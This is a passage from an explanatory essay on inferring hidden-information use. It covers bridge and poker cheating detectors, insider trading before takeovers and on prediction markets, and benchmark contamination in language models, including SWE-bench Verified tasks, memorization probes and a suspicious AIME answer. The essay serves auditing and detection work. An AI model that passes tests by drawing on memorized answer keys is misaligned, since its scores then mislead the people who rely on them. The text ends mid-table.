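He also proposed a simple test for penalty doubles. A player who expects the opponents to fail can double their contract, which increases the penalty if they do fail and the reward if they succeed. Opponents who bid at level *n* have promised *n* + 6 tricks, so the defenders need 8 − *n* to defeat them. Against 4♠, they need four. The analyst estimates how many tricks the doubler could expect from their own cards and the auction, then repeats the estimate with the partner's cards included. The test flags the double if

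tricks expected from one hand < tricks needed ≤ tricks expected from both hands

A double of 4♠ is suspicious if the doubler could expect only two tricks from legitimate information but four after seeing both defenders' hands. If a player who saw both hands would still expect only three, the double was a bad decision even for a cheat, so the test doesn't flag it. The analyst must also check that the double was meant as a penalty, because some doubles ask the partner to lead a particular suit.

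Yan suggested starting with contract bids, penalty doubles and opening leads (the first card of the play), where he had often seen online cheats use their advantage. Defenders gain most from sharing their cards, because one hand of the partnership that won the auction goes face up on the table after the opening lead. Two defenders who have told each other their cards then know where all 52 are.

He saw no easy way to measure how well a detector worked, because cheats rarely identify themselves. One option was to compare its results with the verdicts of expert committees. Another was a double-blind experiment in which organizers asked some partnerships to cheat and others to play honestly. Auditors of AI systems have the same difficulty with real cases, but they can run such an experiment much more easily.

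Cheating in bridge doesn't require a partner. Yan noted that a player could collude with a spectator. In 2020, when the pandemic had moved tournaments online, some well-known players admitted to watching their own table as spectators through a second account, which showed them all four hands. An informed set based only on the partnership's two hands would miss some of what these players could do, such as locating an opponent's queen.

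Some bridge decisions can help show whether a player sees hidden cards. In a two-way finesse, the player can capture a missing queen whichever opponent has it, but must guess which one does. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, use this play to illustrate the value of seeing hidden cards, because an honest player succeeds half the time and a player who sees every hand always succeeds. Twenty correct guesses in a row would happen by chance about once in a million tries. Experts can often guess right more than half the time by counting the cards already played. If they are right 65% of the time, a run of 20 happens about once in 5,500 tries, so the analyst needs to know what the earlier play had revealed.

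### Taking luck out of the score

Poker players had to rely on win rates, which luck affects enormously. Billings and Kan demonstrate this with two simple programs, one that always calls and one that always raises, neither of which has an advantage over the other. Yet in one stretch of 10,000 games, one of them won 0.25 small bets per game (a small bet is the standard unit in the early rounds), several times the usual margin between a professional and a mediocre player.

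The Ignorant Value Assessment Tool, or DIVAT, scores decisions instead of results. For each round of betting, it works out how two sensible players with those cards would have bet if neither tried to deceive the other. It then uses all the cards to calculate how much each player gained or lost by the actual betting compared with this baseline.

In one worked example, Alfred has an ace and a king, and Betty has a seven and a six. With one shared card to come, each player has put in five small bets, and Alfred has a pair of kings. He bets two more. Of the 44 possible last cards, 40 would win the hand for him and four would win it for Betty. If she folds, which is the baseline, Alfred gains the five small bets she has already put in. If she calls, the pot becomes 14, of which he has contributed seven, so his average gain is

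(40/44) × 14 − 7 = 5.73

Betty's call therefore costs her 0.73 small bets on average. She called, received one of her four cards, and won 11 small bets by the end of the hand. DIVAT leaves out the lucky card and gives Alfred a score of about +1.5 for the whole hand, even though he lost.

Removing the luck of the deal makes records much more informative. When a poker program played against itself, DIVAT scores had less than a sixth of the variance of the money won. For a match between two programs of different strength, Billings and Kan estimate that it would take about 7,260 games to show which was better using winnings, but only about 1,200 using DIVAT scores. They cite a proof that a refined version of DIVAT has the same long-run average as the winnings. The method requires a log of every card, including those that players folded, which a poker site has but its customers normally don't.

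A high score doesn't separate hidden access from skill, since a cheat and an excellent player can both do better than the baseline. An older method that Billings and Kan had largely abandoned may be more revealing to an investigator. It compared each decision with the best one for a player who could see everybody's cards, and penalized the difference. This was an unfair measure of skill because it penalized honest players for mistakes they couldn't avoid. When Betty's lucky card arrived, Alfred reasonably bet his pair of kings again, and the method counted that as a mistake because he would have acted differently had he seen her hand.

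That impossible standard is close to the informed reference. A player who folds whenever an opponent has the better hand and attacks whenever the opponent is weak will match it almost perfectly, as the suspect Ravitch described did. An investigator would still need to compare the suspect with honest players of a similar style. Billings and Kan found that the older method favoured cautious players, who less often reach the last round with a doubtful hand and so have fewer chances to make these unavoidable mistakes.

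### Collusion tables

DIVAT scores a contest between two players. In a game with more players, two of them may be working together against the rest. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) extended the idea of scoring decisions to measure how much each player's actions help or harm every other player.

They start with a *value function*, an estimate of how much a player can expect to win from any point in the game. To obtain it, they assume that everyone follows a fixed computer strategy from that point on. Each time player K acts, player J's expected winnings rise or fall. Adding up those changes over a hand gives K's effect on J:

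effect of K on J = sum over K's actions of (J's value after the action − J's value before it)

The same calculation for the dealing of cards gives the effect of chance. The results form a *collusion table*, in which each column shows the effects of one player's actions and each row shows everything that affected one player. Mazrooei and colleagues give this example. They print C's effect on A as +2, but their totals require +1.

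| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

A's actions were worth 8 to B, and B's were worth 13 to A, while both players' actions hurt C. C still won the hand because of the cards, and A and B lost, so the money gives no reason to suspect them.

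A pair's *total impact* is the sum of the four effects that its members have on themselves and each other. For A and B, it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12, compared with −10 for A and C and −14 for B and C. A second score, the *marginal impact*, measures how much more each member's actions help the partner than the other players. A's actions gave B 8 and C −5, a difference of 13. B's gave A 13 and C −7, a difference of 20. The pair therefore scores 13 + 20 = +33, compared with −14 and −19 for the other two pairs.

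Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with identified colluders, so they built artificial players for a shortened, three-player form of hold 'em. They made 14 players, a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Two types were partners, whose strategies came from an altered game in which each valued the other's winnings at 90% of its own. The others included ordinary players, players who defended against collusion, and "accidental colluders", which always helped whoever sat on a particular side. Every possible trio played a million hands.

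The two strong partners won more than anyone else. The two weak partners lost money, though less than other weak players, so anyone looking for suspicious profits would have missed them. The collusion scores ranked both pairs near the top of the 91 possible pairs with either of two value functions.

| Value function | Hands per trio | Score | Rank of strong partners | Rank of weak partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
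| Based on a strong player | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1 | 2 |
| Based on a strong player | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
| Based on a cruder player | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1 | 4 |
| Based on a cruder player | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
| Based on a cruder player | 100,000 | Total impact | 1 | 4 |
| Based on a cruder player | 100,000 | Marginal impact | 1 | 3 |

The other two pairs in each top four were accidental colluders. With a million hands, one of those pairs had the highest marginal impact, so an investigator who began at the top of the list would have started with two players who had no arrangement. Mazrooei and colleagues therefore describe their method as a screen. The 100,000 hands in the smaller trial are realistic for online poker, where professionals often play more than 400,000 a year. But there were only two real partnerships to find, and neither tried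 to disguise its play.

None of the 14 players could see another player's cards. Mazrooei and colleagues distinguish collusion from cheating. Colluding partners make legal moves to help each other, such as always raising after a partner's raise, whatever cards they hold. Cheating players use information that the rules deny them, such as a partner's hole cards. The researchers expected their method to work for cheating too, but didn't test this.

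Judging by their formulas, the two scores would respond differently to a lone cheat such as Greycat. A player who can see every card makes decisions that greatly improve their own prospects. Total impact includes that effect, so it would tend to be higher for every pair that included the cheat. Marginal impact excludes it and counts only favours to a partner, so a lone cheat who treated all opponents alike would have a marginal impact close to zero, however much money they won.

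## How do regulators infer that a trader knew the news first?

Stock-market regulators rarely see what a trader knew, but they eventually learn what the hidden information was. If one company secretly agrees to buy another, the deal is later announced at a recorded minute, and the target's share price usually jumps. A regulator can then search the preceding weeks for trades that looked like poor bets given public information but were excellent bets for someone who knew about the deal. It is harder to establish how an honest trader would have acted than how an honest poker player would have, because people trade for many reasons.

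### A trade that needs the news

A *call option* gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a set date. The option is *out of the money* if the strike price is above the current share price, so using it immediately would lose money.

Suppose a share trades at $100, and an option to buy it for $107 at any time in the next eight weeks costs $3. A trader with $3,000 can buy 30 shares or options on 1,000 shares. In the takeovers that Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2017) examined in *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements*, acquirers offered an average of 31% more than the previous day's share price.

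| Share price when the options expire | Profit on 30 shares | Profit on options on 1,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (no change) | $0 | −$3,000 |
| $107 (an ordinary rise) | +$210 | −$3,000 |
| $131 (a takeover) | +$930 | +$21,000 |

After a takeover, the options are worth (131 − 107) × 1,000 = $24,000. A trader with a good tip might think there is a 90% chance that the deal arrives in time, which gives an expected profit of at least 0.9 × 24,000 − 3,000 = $18,600.

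For a buyer without the tip, the chance of a takeover is a small part of the options' value. Augustin and colleagues report that the average takeover probability in models based on public information is about 4%. Even if all of that 4% fell within the eight weeks, the chance of a takeover would be worth 0.04 × 24,000 = $960. The other $2,040 would have to come from ordinary price rises, and the buyer gets nothing if the final price is below $107. A buyer counting only on a takeover would have to think it at least 12.5% likely to expect to break even.

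The option's expiry date matters too. An investor who merely thinks a company would make an attractive takeover target has reason to pay more for an option that lasts a year, while an eight-week option suits someone who knows roughly when the announcement will come.

The strike and expiry in this example are typical of real cases. Augustin and colleagues reviewed the lawsuits that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, filed between 1990 and 2013 over options trading before takeovers. The defendants had almost always bought calls, with strikes about 7% above the share price and less than two months to expiry. Half the trades took place within 11 days of the announcement. But many people without tips also buy such options, to speculate on a rise or offset a risk elsewhere.

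### Options trading before 1,859 takeovers

To find out how widespread such trading is, Augustin and colleagues looked at 1,859 US takeovers announced between 1996 and 2012. For each target company, they used data from 90 to 30 days before the announcement to model normal options trading, allowing for the share's returns and activity across the market. They then compared the model's predictions with actual trading in the last 30 days. In 467 cases, or 25%, trading in call options was abnormally high at the 5% significance level.

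At that level, 5% of companies would show abnormal trading by chance. To check this, the researchers matched the targets with companies whose shares had behaved similarly but which received no takeover bid. Between 13% and 14% of these controls also had abnormal options trading, so the real false alarm rate was well over twice the expected 5%. If takeovers without a leak show abnormal trading as often as the controls, and every leak produces abnormal trading, a rate of 25% implies leaks in only about 13% of takeovers.

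The amount of extra trading separates the groups more clearly. Takeover targets averaged 11,145 more call contracts than predicted, while the closest controls averaged 1,011 more. Augustin and colleagues also replaced the real announcement dates with random ones, much as the randomization test redraws the hidden fact. They estimated that random dates would produce as much abnormal trading at most one time in a million. This is very strong evidence that some people traded on advance knowledge somewhere in the group, but weak evidence about any particular deal.

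The researchers then looked for public information that could explain the 467 cases. News or rumours had preceded 40 of them, and an activist investor had disclosed a large stake shortly before 17. In 181, there was unusual trading in the shares themselves, which options traders might have noticed. That left 236 cases with no apparent public explanation, though rumours that never reached the news database could still explain some of them. Company insiders who must report their trades had reported no options trades in the 30 days before any of the 1,859 announcements.

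Few of these cases reached court. The SEC sued over insider trading in 43 (9%) of the 467 takeovers with abnormal options trading and in 24 of the 236 that seemed hardest to explain. It also sued in 8% of the takeovers without abnormal trading, so abnormal volume barely predicted a lawsuit. The SEC may have overlooked a useful signal, as Augustin and colleagues suspect, or many illegal trades may be too small to noticeably change a company's total volume. Lawsuits also depend on what investigators can prove, so they are a poor standard for judging a detector.

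### From the announcement back to the trader

Volume figures can show that somebody may have known the news early, but regulators still have to find out who. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does much of this work. It oversees brokers and monitors all trading in shares, options and bonds on behalf of the exchanges. Braine's *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading* describes a process that begins each day with news that has moved a company's share price.

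Investigators start by searching the trades made before the announcement, which can number in the millions, for the most suspicious accounts. Meanwhile, they ask the companies, and any brokers involved, who knew about the event beforehand. They then look for connections between the account holders and the people who knew, using social media and data on who lives near whom. According to FINRA's *Insider Trading Detection* (2024), an investigation takes roughly six to eight months and can end in a 10-to-30-page referral to the SEC or another authority. FINRA made more than 450 referrals in 2023.

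The SEC traditionally started with one company's news and looked for people who had traded its shares. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019), by a former head of the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, describes a second approach that the unit developed after 2010. Investigators start with traders who have repeatedly made well-timed trades just before news from different companies, then look for a source those companies have in common. Software called ARTEMIS searches about 10 billion trading records for such patterns.

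In one case, investigators noticed profitable trades made before two deals that the same law firm was working on, and traced them to the husband of a lawyer at the firm. He had used an account in another person's name and had searched online for how the SEC detects unusual trades.

Two deals from the same law firm are weak statistical evidence. If 20 firms each advised on 5% of deals, a trader who picked two deals at random would pick two from the same firm one time in 20. Five deals would all come from one firm by chance about once in 160,000 tries. With only two deals, the marriage was a more important clue than the shared firm. Few cases began with data analysis. Fortune (2016) counted nine, around 7% of the SEC's insider trading cases since 2014, and noted that referrals from FINRA were a more common start.

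### Why the trade is not enough

Even if a regulator shows that a trader probably knew the news, the trader may not have broken the law. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that insider trading in US securities generally requires a breach of a duty of trust owed to the company, its shareholders or the source of the information. An analyst may legally combine many minor facts into a correct guess that a takeover is coming. The resulting trade can look exactly like one based on a tip, which is the same problem that the careful warehouse agent poses.

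A link between the trader and a source makes access a more likely explanation than skill, and it shows what duty the trader or the source may have broken. Regulators often find such links by asking questions. In the case of Tyler Loudon, FINRA asked BP about its purchase of TravelCenters, whose shares had risen by more than 70% when the deal was announced. Loudon's wife, a BP manager who had worked on the deal, mentioned the inquiry at home. A week later he confessed that he had used what he learned from her to buy TravelCenters shares. She told her supervisor, and Loudon later pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $1.7 million.

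Another case shows that a trade alone may not disprove an innocent explanation. FINRA asked J.P. Morgan about a man who had traded before a deal that the bank was working on. His son, a managing director at the bank, said his father had decided to trade on his own. The son later moved to another firm and passed on tips about three more deals, and this time a friend of his father's placed the trades. The friend became a government witness and recorded the father describing how angry his son had been when the father failed to use a tip.

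Regulators do sometimes bring cases without such a witness. Barkow and Riely, two defence lawyers, discuss an SEC case that rested primarily on trading patterns. Augustin and colleagues still conclude that a conviction often needs wiretaps or other hard evidence. An auditor of an AI system has less to prove than a prosecutor, because showing that the system had hidden access doesn't require showing that anyone broke a duty.

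### Bets on raids and air strikes

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 17 cents therefore implies a probability of about 17%. The two best-known markets are Kalshi, which US regulators license, and Polymarket. Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain under account addresses, or wallets, that don't reveal the owner's name. Anyone can study these trading decisions, but linking them to a person is difficult.

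The most important case so far concerns the US raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Gannon Van Dyke, an army soldier, had been helping to plan the operation since early December. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account around 26 December, staked $33,034 on about 13 bets that events such as Maduro's removal would happen by the end of January, and made a profit of about $409,881.

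Van Dyke's bets closely match what an informed trader would have placed, but they would also fit a reckless gambler who expected an invasion. The rest of the indictment provides evidence to distinguish the two explanations. It cites his part in planning the raid and the secrecy agreements he had signed. It also alleges that he withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and, three days later, asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email.

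Prosecutors announced the charges in April 2026. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, according to ABC News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). Cohen (2026), in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, reported that his trial was due to open on 7 December. Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reported that the court had left one legal question for the trial, which was whether such contracts count as swaps, a type of financial contract that the commodities-fraud rule covers.

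Other cases have not gone as far. Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* describes six new Polymarket wallets that made about $1.2 million from bets on the US and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. One wallet, which made about $553,000, was first used to bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. Other bettors did remarkably well on Google's annual search rankings and on Taylor Swift's engagement.

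In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged a civilian and an army reservist with using military secrets to bet. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* links that case to an account that had placed seven bets on questions such as whether Israel would attack Iran on a particular Friday. In the United States, a political candidate and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast received modest fines.

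The markets also monitor their customers. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that Polymarket has referred dozens of traders to the department. In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly predicted the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

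Here too, insiders get much of their advantage from knowing when something will happen. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) finds that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether an event will happen by a certain date. Someone who knows the schedule can profit from such a contract, as they could from a short-dated option.

### How common is informed betting?

Estimates of informed trading depend heavily on the definition. Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets and nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet's activity in each market on five signals: bet size relative to other traders' bets, bet size relative to the trader's own other bets, profit, closeness to the event, and whether the bets were all on one side. The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. Those bets won 69.9% of the time, more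 than 60 standard deviations above chance, and Mitts and Ofir estimate the anomalous profit at $143 million.

The win rate is less impressive than it looks because profit was one of the five signals, so the screen partly selected bets for having won. The number of flags is also hard to reconcile with leaks being rare. There are about four per wallet, so if every flag were correct, the average trader in the data would have had inside knowledge of about four events. The estimated profit is only about $680 per flag, far below the profits on the Maduro and Iran bets. Mitts and Ofir say they can't rule out coincidence or see whether a winning bet was offset by a losing one elsewhere. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says the scope of the problem "is open for debate".

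A study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, summarized in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, does more to exclude luck. It keeps each account's bets but repeatedly randomizes which side they were on, then checks whether the real profit beats the simulated profits. The study calls about 3% of accounts an informed minority. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners did better than 10,000 such simulations, and that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

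Passing this test can reflect skill as easily as early access to the news. Skill should last, and 44% of the accounts that the study classed as skilled in one sample were still skilled in another. A person with a single secret has no second sample to check, so the researchers looked separately for accounts that opened shortly before one event and became inactive after it, as crypto.news describes. They found 1,950, or about one in 900. A casual bettor with one strong opinion can leave the same record, but these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, which is easier to explain if many of their owners knew something in advance.

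The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit group, focuses on long shots, which it defines as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* identifies wallets that bet in few markets and win more than 75% of their long shots. The group found 556 such wallets, and inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that 152 of them had made $8 million on military markets with a win rate of 97.2%. Because the group selected wallets for their high win rates, the 97.2% figure adds little evidence that these traders had inside information.

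A simpler statistic from the same group is stronger evidence because it includes losing bets. More than half of all long shots on military markets succeed, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, although their prices imply that at most 35% should. The winners may not all have had secret information, because the group also found that professional traders and automated accounts appear to copy likely insiders. A copier's bets correlate with the hidden fact just as an insider's do, but the copier has seen only earlier bets on a public ledger, which are visible information.

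### Turning profit into bits

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proved a result that connects a bettor's profit to the amount of information behind it. Take a series of even-odds bets, each of which doubles the stake or loses it, on events that are as uncertain to the public as a coin toss. A bettor gets a tip before each one that is right with probability *p*, and stakes a fraction *f* of their money on it. On average, the number of times their money doubles per bet is

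growth = p × log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − f)

Staking too little wastes the tip, and staking everything means ruin the first time it is wrong. The best fraction is 2*p* − 1, which gives

maximum growth = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is the *mutual information* between the tip and the outcome, the average number of bits by which the tip reduces uncertainty about what will happen.

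| Tip is right | Best stake | Doublings per bet | $100 after 10 bets at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.03 | $122 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 | $370 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | $3,970 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | $102,400 |

More generally, side information can raise a bettor's long-run growth rate by at most its mutual information with the outcome. If the odds aren't even and the market price is *q*, a bettor who knows that the true probability is *p* can achieve

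p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

doublings per bet. For long shots at 35 cents of which half succeed, that is about 0.07. The gap between 35% and 50% looks striking, but each bet carries little information.

Dollar profits can mislead in the opposite direction, by making the evidence look stronger than it is. Van Dyke allegedly turned $33,034 into about $443,000, a factor of 13.4, or 3.7 doublings. If the prices were fair, a bettor with no tip would have at most a 1 in 13.4 chance of doing so well, by the same rule that limited false alarms when the auditor placed the bets. If one Polymarket account in a hundred made an equally risky set of bets, luck alone could produce up to about 1,300 such winners. Even a bettor with a perfect source could not sustain 3.7 doublings per event. On events that the market prices at 7.5%, the source would be worth only 0.38 doublings per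 event on average, because it would usually report that nothing is going to happen.

A sustained record is more informative. Suppose a trader turns $100 into $1.64 million over 100 bets, which is 14 doublings, and the best possible use of public information would have produced four. A trader without hidden information beats the best public strategy by *k* doublings or more with a probability of at most 1 in 2ᵏ, so luck would produce the ten extra doublings less than once in a thousand tries. An investigator could allow five doublings for luck, which would be too few at most about 3% of the time, and conclude that at least five bits had leaked. An auditor could do the same calculation for an AI system that trades, such as a language model with an insider tip, or for one that only gives probabilities, by treating each forecast as a bet.

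The result is only a minimum, because a trader may know far more than their bets exploit if they are cautious or spread their orders to hide what they know. It also depends on the figure of four doublings for public skill, which nobody can observe directly. Most importantly, the investigator needs the trader's whole record, because someone without any tip could open 20 wallets, bet them in different directions and abandon the losers. The remaining wallet's record would then suggest that the trader had several bits of secret information.

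## What have benchmark contamination studies found?

Benchmarks come with answer keys, so an auditor who suspects contamination knows exactly what the hidden information would be. The auditor also has hundreds of decisions by the same model and can often run the test again. This usually makes the evidence better than a trader's record, but it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from memorization or from competence in the subject.

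### Passing a test that asks for something unstated

The closest match to the two-set rule is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible.

The tasks belong to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a change that fixes the bug. The benchmark then runs tests that the model never sees, which check that the bug is gone and that the change hasn't broken anything else. Because the tests come from the programmers who made the original repair, they sometimes check for details of that repair.

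In a task from the code-checking tool pylint, the original programmers put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the bug report, so a working repair that called the function `read_type_hint` would fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives a more extreme example from the original SWE-bench, where a solution had to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message. The programmers had settled on the wording in a discussion that the model couldn't see.

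A task from the web framework Django requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter that might date from Django 4.1 or 4.2. The parameter is hidden information because the model was working on code from before anyone had added it. But the model may have learned about it only from the public release notes for a later version of Django, without ever seeing the benchmark's answer.

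A matching name can be strong evidence of hidden access. Suppose 2% of honest solvers would pick the required name by luck, while 80% of solvers that remember it would use it. A match then multiplies the odds of hidden access by 40, and three matches in unrelated projects multiply them by 64,000. A match on `get_annotation` is weaker evidence because it is a fairly natural name for a function that gets annotations, and OpenAI concedes that some models might guess it.

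The strength of the evidence from the 31 solved tasks therefore depends on how hard they really were. OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 26 they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

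The 59.4% figure applies only to this deliberately difficult subset. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate for the whole set.

A flawed task can still be solvable. One task describes a single bug in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests check fixes for three bugs. A thorough model could pass by finding and fixing all three.

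If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a score of 93.9%, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 on average. An auditor can't tell from the score whether the model remembered many of the answers or a strong model can infer much more from a bug report than the reviewers expected.

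### Asking models to recite the answer

OpenAI next looked for memorized answers directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the bug report, the tests and the *gold patch* (the original human repair), and had up to 15 turns to try to draw out details. A judge model graded how much each answer added to what the prompts had already revealed. A second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

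All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their repairs. The most convincing example came from Gemini, which was given only a task's identification number and produced details of the bug report and the gold patch, including the line numbers of the change. Skill can't explain this, because a model can't work out those details from an identification number.

The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence because the prompt hinted that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and most programmers could turn that hint into a line of code. GPT-5.2 also handled a missing password, as the gold patch does. This is more revealing, though a careful programmer might have added it anyway.

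Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the public project before the repair, and any model attempting the task would see them. Quoting them shows that Claude had memorized part of the project, but this would have given it little advantage.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't show how often it helped them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how common such memories are. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and checked whether its answers contained details they hadn't yet provided. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled content from the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The second figure is more useful because the first also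 counts weaker signs, such as naming an affected file or function, which somebody who knows Django well could also do.

### A preference for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method that tests for exposure without asking the model to solve or recite anything. The method relies on the order of questions in many datasets being arbitrary. A language model assigns a probability to any text. If that probability is higher for the dataset in its published order than in shuffled orders, the model has probably seen the published file, since skill at answering the questions can't produce this difference.

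The basic version is the same randomization test, with shuffled copies of the dataset instead of redrawn facts. With 100 shuffles, p can't fall below about 0.01. Oren and colleagues got much smaller p-values by splitting the dataset into 50 blocks. In each block, they compared the log-probability of the published order with the average for shuffled orders, then tested whether the average difference across blocks was above zero.

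To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, repeating some sets more than others. The test easily detected every set that appeared at least ten times but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. They then examined five public models and found little evidence of contamination. The most suspicious result, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, had p = 0.001, which is borderline after allowing for the number of tests they ran.

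*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual datasets and flagged almost all the models it tried. The two results are compatible because the datasets were different. But the method can raise false alarms when a dataset's order isn't random, for instance when similar questions are grouped together. Oren and colleagues guarded against this by including a model trained only on medical papers, which shouldn't assign a higher probability to any dataset's published order than to a shuffled one.

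These results are now mainly of historical interest. The method needs the model's probabilities for the text, which companies selling access to their models often don't provide. It also detects only close copies of the whole file, so it would miss a model that had read the same questions scattered across discussion forums.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer key

Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys. A capable model that works out the answer will usually get it right and be marked wrong, while one that has memorized the key may repeat the error. These errors can therefore distinguish memorization from skill, which normally lead to the same answer.

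Suppose a multiple-choice test has 30 questions with wrong answers in the key, and a model that hasn't seen the key would pick each of those answers 5% of the time. It would match the key on one or two of them on average, and the chance of 12 or more matches is roughly one in a hundred million. But whoever wrote the key may have made common mistakes. If models that haven't seen the key make the same mistakes 40% of the time, 12 matches is the expected number. The best questions for detecting access to the key are therefore those where the key is wrong for an arbitrary reason, such as a typing error that changed B to D.

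The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified are a programming version of this. They reject correct repairs that differ from the original one, so a repair passes only if it matches an arbitrary choice in the original.

A correct answer can also be suspicious if it doesn't follow from the model's own work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability written as a fraction in lowest terms. The model arrived at 27,903/32,768 and wrote that the two numbers add up to 237. They add up to 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem.

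Anthropic suspected memorization, but the model may instead have corrected an error without writing down the correction. It had correctly counted 27,904 favourable cases before wrongly subtracting one. Without that subtraction, the fraction reduces to 109/128, and 109 + 128 = 237. Unlike an outside auditor, who would have had only the strange sum as evidence, Anthropic could check the training data. It found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that its filters had missed.

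### Finding the bug without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a bug report and the name of the project, and asked which file needed repair. They withheld the project's code, which an honest solver would need. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on bug reports from other popular projects.

Some bug reports name the file, but this doesn't explain the gap. The share that do is similar in the Verified reports (27.0%) and the others (25.7%), and the gap remained when Liang and colleagues left those reports out.

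A model might name the right files in Django because it knows the project well, as a programmer who uses Django daily would, rather than because it remembers the benchmark's answers. Liang and colleagues therefore tested the models on newer bug reports from the same projects, and they did worse than on Verified. This suggests that the models remembered particular tasks as well as the layout of the projects. But the newer reports may have been harder, or the code may have moved since the models were trained.

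A second experiment removed whole functions from a file and asked the models to rewrite them. On the SWE-bench sets, up to 35% of the five-token sequences in a model's version matched the repaired code, compared with at most 18% elsewhere. In a third experiment, the models saw only the code just before a repaired passage and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini had the lowest rate, 11.7%. Liang and colleagues had no comparison set for this experiment, and short passages can be easy to guess, so the rates probably overstate memorization.

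All ten models named the Verified files correctly more often than files from other projects. Liang and colleagues took this consistency as a sign that companies train on similar data, but easier questions in Verified could also explain it.

### Changing the question

Auditors can disguise the original questions instead of comparing results on different ones. Chen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench projects so that the code looked unfamiliar but still worked as before, including the bug. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered parts of the code, and rewrote passages near the repair. For instance, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

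| Model and tasks | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Average actions, original | Average actions, disguised |
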